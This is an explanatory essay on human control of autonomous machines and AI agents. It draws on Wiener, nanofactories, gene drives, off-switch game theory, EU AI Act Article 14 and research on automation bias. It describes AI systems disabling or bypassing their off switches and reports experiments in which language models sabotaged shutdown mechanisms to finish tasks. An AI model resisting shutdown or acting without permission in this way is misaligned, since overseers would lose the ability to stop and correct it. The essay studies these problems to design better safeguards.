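Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) uses cybernetics to attack the common belief that a machine must always remain open to human interference because people made it. He recalls that people had dismissed Butler's prediction on these grounds. He points out that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas newer ones also did some of the thinking. He cites programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

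Wiener's main argument is that people may be too slow to control a machine, even one no more intelligent than they are. People control a machine by observing what it does, working out what is wrong and then acting. If the machine finishes first, their criticism is correct but too late to be useful. Wiener compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about his position. Likewise, a working off switch doesn't help someone who lacks the information to know when to press it.

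One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage from a steady process is roughly

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If the factory makes 50,000 unsaleable bottles a day, a delay of 180 days leaves the owner with 9 million of them. Doubling the speed of the machines doubles that number unless he also halves the delay. Wiener therefore argues that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with what the machines can do. When it cannot, they should be sure before they start that the purpose they have given the machine is the one they want. He imagines a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war. Since nobody could train it on real wars, it would learn from a war game, and if the game's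 scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points in a war that destroyed the country.

He also thought that people want two incompatible things from a capable servant. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he suspected that many clever Greek slaves in Rome ended up directing less intelligent masters.

One remedy that follows from the formula is to make the bottle factory's line halt by itself when the warehouse is full, which would cut the delay to almost nothing without any human attention. But this would only work for failures that somebody foresaw, and Wiener was most worried about learning machines, whose strategies their own designers could not foresee.

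### Assemblers and nanofactories

Delay does far more harm when the machine copies itself, because the rate then rises while people are still deciding what to do. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build objects, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. Suppose that one assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and that each copy then does the same. After 36 such periods, or ten hours, there would be 2³⁶ assemblers, about 68 billion. By Drexler's figures, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, if their chemicals did not run out long before.

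An hour's delay in responding to a bottle factory adds an hour's worth of bottles, but in the same hour these assemblers double 3.6 times, so there are 12 times as many of them.

The danger depends mainly on where an assembler gets its chemicals. An assembler in a vat stops when the vat is empty, but a free-living one could find raw materials and energy in the natural world, as bacteria do. Journalists later took up Drexler's name for this danger, "grey goo". Such an assembler would need only to move about, feed itself and carry its own instructions, all without intelligence or intentions.

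Chris Phoenix and Drexler returned to the problem in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) and argued that nobody needs a machine with those abilities. They describe a nanofactory, a box in which molecular machines, fixed in place, join small parts into larger ones. It runs on purified chemicals, outside power and instructions from a computer, and it cannot move around or use natural materials. It can build a second nanofactory if its owner orders one, so output can still grow exponentially, and 30 doublings would turn one factory into about a billion. But the growth continues only as long as people supply chemicals and power and place an order for each round. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, since manufacturers would lose nothing by it.

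In terms of Bengio and colleagues' three pillars, this design removes affordances but keeps productivity. It is perhaps the clearest argument that a technology can provide its benefits without being able to run unaided. It has two limits. First, a nanofactory makes whatever its owner orders, including weapons, which Phoenix and Drexler themselves considered a more serious problem than runaway replication. Keeping a person in charge of every use protects against accidents but not against deliberate misuse by that person. Second, the argument suits work that can be done inside a box. A task spread across a continent may be much harder without machines that travel and multiply by themselves.

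All this is speculation about machines that nobody has built. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in a public exchange with Drexler that molecular assemblers of this kind could not work. If he was right, the argument about nanofactories is relevant only as an argument about design.

### Gene drives

Biologists have made gene drives, pieces of DNA that do spread by themselves. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A gene on only one of the paired chromosomes therefore reaches half the offspring, while a gene drive reaches more than half.

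In the usual laboratory design, the drive encodes a protein that cuts DNA and a guide that directs the cut to the matching place on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the gap using the intact chromosome as a template, and so copies the drive across. If this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, an animal that inherited one copy of the drive passes it on as though it had two.

The effect on a population takes a few lines of algebra. Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies at that position, and let c be the probability that the copying works. With random mating, a fraction q² of animals carry two copies and pass the drive to all their offspring. A fraction 2q(1 − q) carry one copy and pass it on with probability (1 + c)/2. In the next generation the frequency is

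q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + c q(1 − q)

For an ordinary gene c is zero, so q′ = q and a gene that starts at 1% stays there on average. With c = 0.95, and assuming that the drive does its carriers no harm and meets no resistance, it spreads as follows:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the drive | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.2% | 13.5% | 24.6% | 42.2% | 65.4% | 86.9% |

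By the eighth generation, about 98% of animals carry at least one copy. While the drive is rare, its frequency multiplies by 1.95 each generation, so starting from 0.01% rather than 1% delays the spread by only about seven generations, or about seven months in a mosquito that breeds once a month.

Real drives face obstacles that are missing from the formula. A cell sometimes repairs the cut by rejoining the ends, which can alter the site so that the guide no longer matches it. The animal's descendants then inherit resistance. A drive that harms its carriers also spreads more slowly. Even so, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) reported a drive against a malaria mosquito that reached every insect in their laboratory cages within 7 to 11 generations. The drive disrupted a gene that females need to reproduce, and the caged populations collapsed.

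A gene drive has no goal and makes no choices. The same chemical reaction happens in each carrier, whatever the consequences, so it fails nearly every test of agency, as the landmine does. But it is more autonomous than a driverless taxi, because scientists decide on its purpose and release, and nobody decides anything afterwards. They could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but nobody would direct that one after its release either.

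The daisy-chain drive is an attempt to build a limit into the organism itself. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive split into elements that depend on one another. In a chain of three, element C causes B to be copied, and B causes A to be copied, which carries the change the scientists want. Nothing copies C, so it passes to half the offspring like an ordinary gene.

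Suppose somebody releases a single animal with two copies of every element. Its descendants always mate with wild animals, each pair leaves two surviving young, copying never fails and the elements do no harm. Each carrier of C then passes C to one of its young on average, so the number of C carriers never grows. But each carrier of C passes B to both young, one more than chance would give, so the number of B carriers grows each generation by the number of C carriers. In the same way, the number of A carriers grows by the number of B carriers.

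| Generation | Carriers of a self-sustaining drive | Carriers of C | Carriers of B | Carriers of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 20 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 40 | 382 |

The chain replaces exponential growth with much slower growth. C will probably burden its carriers a little, and then it dwindles away. B loses its advantage once C has gone, and A loses its advantage once B has gone. Noble and colleagues also found that the chain could turn into a self-sustaining drive if the elements exchanged DNA so that one came to copy itself. They proposed using very different guide sequences to make such an exchange unlikely.

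Daisy chains do for an organism roughly what Phoenix and Drexler wanted for a factory, though the benefit differs. A drive that runs out has to start with many more animals than one that keeps spreading, and a campaign against malaria across Africa would need releases in one region after another. Advocates of daisy chains see this as partly a merit, since each community could decide on releases in its own surroundings.

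### A future built on tools

A scenario from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler helped to found in 1986, describes a similar bargain for AI. *AI Pathways*, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers in 2025, sets out two possible worlds for 2035. One is decentralised and emphasises defensive technology. The other relies on "Tool AI", which the project describes as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress "without replacing human judgment".

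The scenario's central assumption is that narrow tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). It also assumes that developers and governments choose to improve tools rather than agents, and keep to that choice. The Foresight Institute presents both worlds as plausible only under specific conditions. It offers them for critique and stress-testing, and does not predict or endorse either.

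People stay in charge in this world because the systems assist them and do not act autonomously. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of an interview with Erkers, *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), the approach also prioritises human oversight and democratic control. The project's definition is looser than that of a pure tool, which would display answers and leave every action to people. It rules out "too much general or agentic intelligence", so somebody has to decide how much is too much. The Erewhonians took years to make a similar decision about a mangle. Requiring systems to be narrow does not settle the matter either, since a driverless taxi is narrow but acts autonomously.

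The scenario also provides for people whose labour is no longer needed. National and regional funds would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. One reader of the launch announcement welcomed this because people without wages could still have income and influence as owners. But owning a share in a factory gives a citizen little say over its day-to-day operation. A society could keep humans in charge of AI in general even if it no longer needed most of them as workers.

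According to the scenario, nearly every expert the project interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The same reader contrasted this with his own surveys of two online forums where people discuss AI risk. A ban on AI agents had little support on either forum, and on one only one of 39 respondents voted for it. A member of the project replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution, which would leave societies free to develop more general AI later, when they were better prepared. The survey option implied a permanent ban, so the two results are compatible. Both groups were small, and neither was a random sample.

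Critics object that societies that used agents would outcompete those that did not. If one country's laboratories wait for a person to approve each experiment and another's do not, the second country will run more experiments. Buyers want agents for the same speed that worried Wiener, and Butler's professor had already warned that whoever neglects the best machines falls behind. Restraint is also hard to sustain when agents improve gradually, because no single version is an obvious place to stop.

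The objection is strong if the world relies on voluntary restraint, but weaker if the leading countries enforce a common limit, or if agents make enough expensive mistakes that checking their work uses up the time they save. A delay is also less demanding than a permanent ban. Keep The Future Human's essay *Engineering the future*, which defends a similar path, proposes not replacing people with machines "at least for a while", and building other forms of AI along with the institutions to govern them. Whether competition would allow even a delay is an economic question, and the scenario can only assume an answer.

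Other scenarios make similar assumptions easier to see. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British government planning document, includes a future called "Augmented Growth", in which humans stay in the loop for most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. International standards also keep AI systems mostly secure, and countries cooperate closely. The document also describes futures in which AI displaces many workers or security measures fail to contain the harm. *AI in 2035*, another hopeful scenario, assumes that generally useful agents are about ten years away. That assumption looks much less plausible after only a year or so, because companies already sell agents that work through long software tasks by themselves. Any part of the scenario that depends on it needs other support.

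Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely, even though a fuller story is usually easier to believe. Suppose that the Tool AI world needs three things: tools that deliver most of the benefits, an agreement among the leading countries to hold back agents, and compliance with it until 2035. If each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions on which anyone can enter a forecast until 2030. This at least lets people dispute some of the conditions separately.

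## What it means for a human to be in control

Scenarios in which people stay in charge of AI often do not specify what those people would do. A person can control a machine by directing each step, by approving each action before it happens, by stopping the process, or by setting the terms on which it runs. A person can have one of these powers without the others. A passenger in a driverless taxi can ask the car to pull over but cannot steer it. Scientists who release a gene drive have decided what it will do, but they cannot approve or stop its later steps.

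### Four kinds of control

| Kind of control | With a tool | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Directing each step | Automatic, since nothing happens otherwise | Given up, by definition |
| Approving each action | Automatic, since the user performs the action | Only if designers make the agent pause and ask |
| Stopping the process | Usually automatic, since the user can put the tool down | Only if somebody builds a way to stop it that works in time |
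| Setting terms in advance | Partly, through the choice of tool and its settings | Only if people can state the terms and the agent keeps to them |

Someone using a hammer directs every blow, so she doesn't need a separate power to approve each one. She can always stop using a tool, but that may not stop its effects. A rifle is tool-like, for example, but the person firing it can't call back a bullet.

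Engineers call a person who must approve each action "in the loop" and a person who watches and may intervene "on the loop". The first phrase is ambiguous. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) adopts a distinction between systems in which people decide and AI advises, and systems in which AI decides and asks people for help with some cases. Companies often describe both as having a human in the loop, although the person has much less control in the second.

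### Whether a system follows human reasons

A person can hold these powers on paper without being in control. Someone who approves hundreds of actions a day without understanding them is an example. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an account of "meaningful human control" that tries to identify what such a person lacks. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, the account sets two conditions:

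- Tracking: the system's behaviour changes when the relevant reasons of the relevant people change.
- Tracing: at least one person who helped to design or operate the system understands what it can do, and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Suppose a ceasefire removes an army's reason to kill anyone who crosses a certain field. Its soldiers stop shooting, but its landmines still explode, so the mines do not track the army's reasons. This test for tracking resembles the one Kenton and colleagues use for agency, but it varies what people have reason to want instead of what actions lead to. Williamson's humanoids also fail it, because nothing the townspeople come to value can change how the humanoids guard them. Forster's Machine fails the tracing condition, because nobody alive understands all of it.

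Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or hold a button, so an unattended machine could be under meaningful control. Watching a machine closely might not be enough to meet both conditions.

The account is harder to apply when people have several reasons at once. Some are proximal, meaning they concern the next action, such as braking now. Others are distal, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. If a self-driving car merges perfectly but hurries a passenger who wanted to get home safely, it tracks her proximal reasons but misses a distal one.

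Baum and colleagues also discuss an objection from the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who argues that a system should track the reasons that really count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate its owner. But some of those reasons, such as the reason to prevent suffering, may apply to everybody. A system that tracked only such reasons would behave well without being under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people because of their roles, such as a professor's special reason to make time for her own students. They accept that this reply limits the account to cases where somebody holds such a role.

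### The Secretary Agent

Their "Secretary Agent", which handles a research leader's correspondence, shows how hard distal reasons are to protect. If it deals with 40 messages an hour and she needs a minute to check each one, approving every action would take her 40 minutes of every hour.

Suppose instead that she reads a summary every Friday. During the week the agent has declined many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But most of the people it turned away were her own students, who tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled the diary. She could not see this from any single refusal, or from a count of meetings accepted and declined. Even if the summary did show it, she would read it after the students had missed their supervision.

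Cheng and Cheng propose, as a compromise, that the agent ask for approval only under set conditions, such as a large financial impact or low confidence. This would catch an unusual payment but miss the students, because none of the refusals looked risky. They also suggest that the system might safely automate similar actions that people repeatedly approve. This is reasonable if the approvals reflect judgement. But if the overseer has begun to click "yes" out of habit, as research on automation gives some reason to expect, the system would automate actions she had stopped checking.

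Baum and colleagues would have her do more of the work before the agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. For the research leader it might include:

- Purposes: answer routine messages and keep her diary manageable.
- Limits on authority: decline unsolicited media requests, but never forward an unpublished manuscript.
- Considerations: supervising students has a strong claim on her time.
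- Conditions for handing back: ask her when a case is new or the stakes are high, or when refusals begin to fall mainly on one group.

The agenda has to state reasons as well as rules, because a new fact can make a usually correct rule wrong in a particular case. For instance, the agent should normally decline an unsolicited request from a journalist, but perhaps not if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. She could not list every exception in advance.

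Once the agenda is written, developers still have to get the agent to follow it. They can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build restrictions into its software, monitor it, and limit what it can reach. The leader then compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda before the next round. If she discovers the pattern of refusals at this stage, she may realise that she never wrote down her commitment to her students. The agent's records must be clear enough for her to notice the pattern, and her revisions must change what the agent does next.

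This works better than approval or a weekly summary because the agenda gives her a standard to check against and gives the agent a reason to interrupt her during the week. She still has to think of the right warning signs. If she misses one, the first group of students may lose their meetings before she learns how to protect the next.

Baum and colleagues raise the objection that their method could create an illusion of control. A carefully written agenda and regular inspections might satisfy an auditor without changing how the agent behaves. They answer that their conditions make it possible to recognise this illusion, but they do not claim that the conditions prevent it. They also admit that the method takes a lot of the leader's time and attention, and that an unsupported person will fail at it however good the software is.

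Another objection is about moral luck, the influence of chance on how we judge people. Two leaders might write equally careful agendas, but only one might meet a case that hers did not cover. Baum and colleagues respond by separating answerability from blame. If a confidential draft leaks in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the leader owes its author an explanation, because protecting the draft was part of her role and she had the chance to take precautions. She owes this explanation even if bad luck gives her a good excuse. The provider may be fully answerable as well. On this view, somebody has to respond to the author, but it remains open who should pay for the damage.

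They think current agents probably do not meet their conditions, and that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

### The off-switch game

An agent's agenda can include an instruction to hand a decision back to a human, but the agent may calculate that it is more likely to achieve its goal by going ahead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the problem with a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

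*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. In the game, the robot can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot aims for what she values, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot's options have these expected values:

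- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for her decision: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If she never errs, waiting is worth 6, because she allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Waiting is better than acting when 6 − 10e is more than 2, or when e is below 0.4.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Waiting is better while e is below |
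|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

A robot that is 99% sure should therefore ignore anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. When the possible loss is larger, the robot should wait even for people who err more often. If a bad outcome means a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

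The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when less is at stake. They set the probability of an error at 1 ÷ (1 + exp(|U|/β)), where U is the value of the action and β measures how unreliable the person is. With β = 5, the person errs 45% of the time over an action worth 1, but 12% of the time over an action worth 10.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

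gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × k

Here s is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and k is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting when it is unsure and her decisions are informative. A toddler alone in a driverless car might press a big red button for reasons unrelated to the driving, so s is close to zero and the car is right not to offer the button.

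Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of value grows as the robot has more options.

The argument assumes that the robot shares the person's goals, that its uncertainty is accurate, and that she knows enough to judge the action. It also assumes that the game has only one round, that the robot loses nothing by asking, and that her decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide by itself.

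Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that learns from a person's signals. It finds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone.

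The assumption that asking has no downside matters a great deal for an agent that takes many small actions. If each question lowers the payoff by c, waiting is worth 6 − 10e − c. With an error rate e of 10%, the robot in the example should wait only if c is below 3. Few of the Secretary Agent's messages would be worth that much of the research leader's time.

The criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) is more damaging, because it concerns the situation in which people most need an off switch. Carey imagines that a programmer has a 10% chance of typing a plus sign where the robot's reward formula needs a minus. Half of the time, a certain action would be worth −50 to the person, but the faulty robot values it at +54. This happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain by working properly. An off switch doesn't help, because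 the faulty robot is certain of its wrong formula, even though it is still uncertain about what the person wants, and so has no incentive to obey.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told to, the person can average +0.9. Even this fails if the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which she can press the switch. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can check, rather than on a correct description of human values. Engineers who had such a description would have much less need for the switch.

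A robot with the right goals may also bypass a person who knows less than it does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that helps someone to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

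| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the AI runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI sometimes act without asking, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the AI less, made the AI ask less often.

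The bypass benefits her here, but an observer who knew only that the AI acted without permission could not tell whether it was serving her or had escaped her control. She might reasonably prefer an AI that always asks, even with the lower average.

A designer could enforce that preference by ranking it above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all five conditions in a standard definition of corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements. The agent then has no incentive to give up its off switch to make more coffee, but Carey's worry about errors in the code applies to these rewards too.

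### What Article 14 requires

Legislators have begun to demand some of these powers without waiting for theorists to agree. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Baum and colleagues, the people who oversee such a system must be able, among other things, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
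- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must make oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

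No company has to comply with the duties for high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 14 focuses on people's ability to stop or override a system. It also requires them to understand the system, which resembles the tracing condition, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Baum and colleagues argue that a normative agenda is compatible with the article, and that effective oversight may require an agent to have one. They leave open whether deploying an agent that fails their conditions would break the law.

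*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that Article 14 is too vague about stopping because it does not define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies a halt. The Act separately requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. But the provider writes the instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way to discover the risk. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but no authority has the power to use the stop button that Article 14 requires.

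### A duty to keep agents interruptible

Perez, a law professor, argues that people need more than a button to be able to stop something. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, though it was marked and in plain view and anyone was allowed to use it. He died ten days later. With an AI agent, people may also disagree about who has the authority to stop it, what evidence that person needs, and whose knowledge counts.

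An agent is also harder to switch off than an escalator because it has no single switch. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its links to other programs, the server that runs the scaffold, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If one firm stops the model, the scaffold may still carry out instructions the model has already given. If another firm cuts the link to one program, the scaffold may try a different program. None of these measures recalls a message the agent has already sent or reverses a payment it has already made.

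Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to make stopping possible. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. The firms involved would have to agree on a plan before deployment. They would also have to verify who is ordering a stop, since an agent that obeys anyone is easy to hijack.

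The controls should work without the agent's cooperation. Perez bases this conclusion partly on the theory of off switches and partly on experiments in which language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Since a model acts only through its scaffold, an operator can withdraw the scaffold's passwords or close its connections, whatever text the model produces. This is close to Carey's recommendation of a small, reliable mechanism, here placed outside the agent.

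Perez supports the proposal with an analysis of 1,213 incidents of harm from an AI incident database. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases a stop would have been possible, but either the means or the authority was missing, and in 506 of those it was the authority. The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, where the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. If that pattern holds, giving officials the power to halt agentic systems would achieve little unless developers also had to build the means to stop them.

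The evidence for this last step is thin. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Two language models did the initial coding, and Perez settled some of the disagreements. The models were least consistent when judging how autonomous a system was. The database also misses incidents that nobody reported, including many in which someone prevented the harm in time. The way agents work gives stronger support for the proposal, since a firm that controls only one of the six places cannot be sure of stopping the whole agent.

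Perez also wants public agencies to have emergency power to order companies that supply computing or host models to interrupt an agent when this is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Such a power could itself cause harm. In June 2026 the United States government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until July. It disputed that the danger justified the order. The government had relied on export controls because no law dealt with stopping AI. Under Perez's proposal, the agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users and state the conditions for resuming service. The order would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies affected could seek prompt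 review.

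## The human as backup: evidence from automation

The power to stop an agent helps only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong. The usual plan is to give that job to a person, who serves as the human backup. Engineers have reason to expect this to work, because if two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. If a machine errs in 1% of cases and a person checking it misses 10% of its errors, only 0.1% of cases should end in an uncaught error.

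### When a second check helps

In 1,000 cases, this machine makes 10 errors and the person catches nine of them. If she also wrongly overrides 0.5% of the 990 correct outputs, she adds about five errors, for a total of six, which is still fewer than the machine's 10. If she becomes less attentive and catches only 30% of the machine's errors, seven remain, and her own five bring the total to 12, which is more than the machine would make alone.

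In general, if the machine errs with probability p, and the person catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct outputs, then

errors per case = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

She reduces the number of errors only if pc is greater than (1 − p)w. With the figures above, she has to catch 49.5% of the machine's errors to break even.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Share she catches | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total |
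|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

The last row shows what happens as machines improve. Once the machine errs in fewer than about 1 in 200 cases, a person with this rate of wrong overrides adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every machine error. The table doesn't show whether real teams of people and AI have reached that point.

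Some errors often do more harm than others, and a simple count ignores this. Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override. The machine alone does 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm. With the inattentive person, the total is 7 × 20 + 5 = 145, so she is worth keeping even though she raises the number of errors. The case for a human backup is therefore strongest where a missed error is disastrous and a wrong override does little harm, as when a doctor orders one more test.

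The calculation also assumes that her catch rate stays the same whatever the machine does. This is rarely true, partly because the same cases tend to be hard for both. Fog, for example, makes it harder for both a car's cameras and its driver to see. If eight of the machine's 10 errors fall in cases where she catches only half, and she catches 95% of the other two, she misses about four errors instead of one. With her five wrong overrides, the total is about nine, only slightly fewer than the 10 errors there would be with no check.

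The machine's output also affects her judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, so a person who reads the machine's answer before forming her own is no longer giving an independent second opinion. And when the machine is nearly always right, she comes to see checking as a waste of time and catches a smaller share of its errors, so her reliability as a backup is not independent of the machine's.

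### Levels and functions of automation

How much a backup can do depends on what the machine leaves to her. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. In the version that later researchers usually cite, they run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
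|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring her |

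A person in the loop works at level 5, and a person on the loop works at level 6 or 7. Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a small engineering change, but it reverses what happens when she isn't paying attention. At level 5 the machine does nothing without her approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless she objects.

A machine can do one part of a job and leave the rest to a person, which a single scale of automation doesn't show. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A route planner gathers and analyses traffic data by itself and proposes a route, but leaves the driving to the driver. Two systems that both "keep a human in the loop" can therefore leave that person with quite different work, and she may lose different skills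 as a result.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her main examples were process plants, such as chemical works. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

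Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few moves, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. An expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. She also finds it harder to tell whether a swing in the readings comes from a fault or from her own clumsy correction.

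The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. She is also taking over because something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

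Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions faster than people, since nobody can then check each decision as it happens.

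She concluded that the first automated plants worked as well as they did partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, which later operators would not have done. She also concluded that the systems that need human help least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper with no original experiment, and some steps in its argument are stronger than others. The claim about checking is the easiest to dispute, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a driver can see that a road is closed without being able to plan a better route across the city. The argument also shows only that a human backup is less effective in practice than in theory, not that she is useless. By the earlier calculation, even someone who catches a third of rare disasters may be worth her wages.

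### Losing track of what the machine is doing

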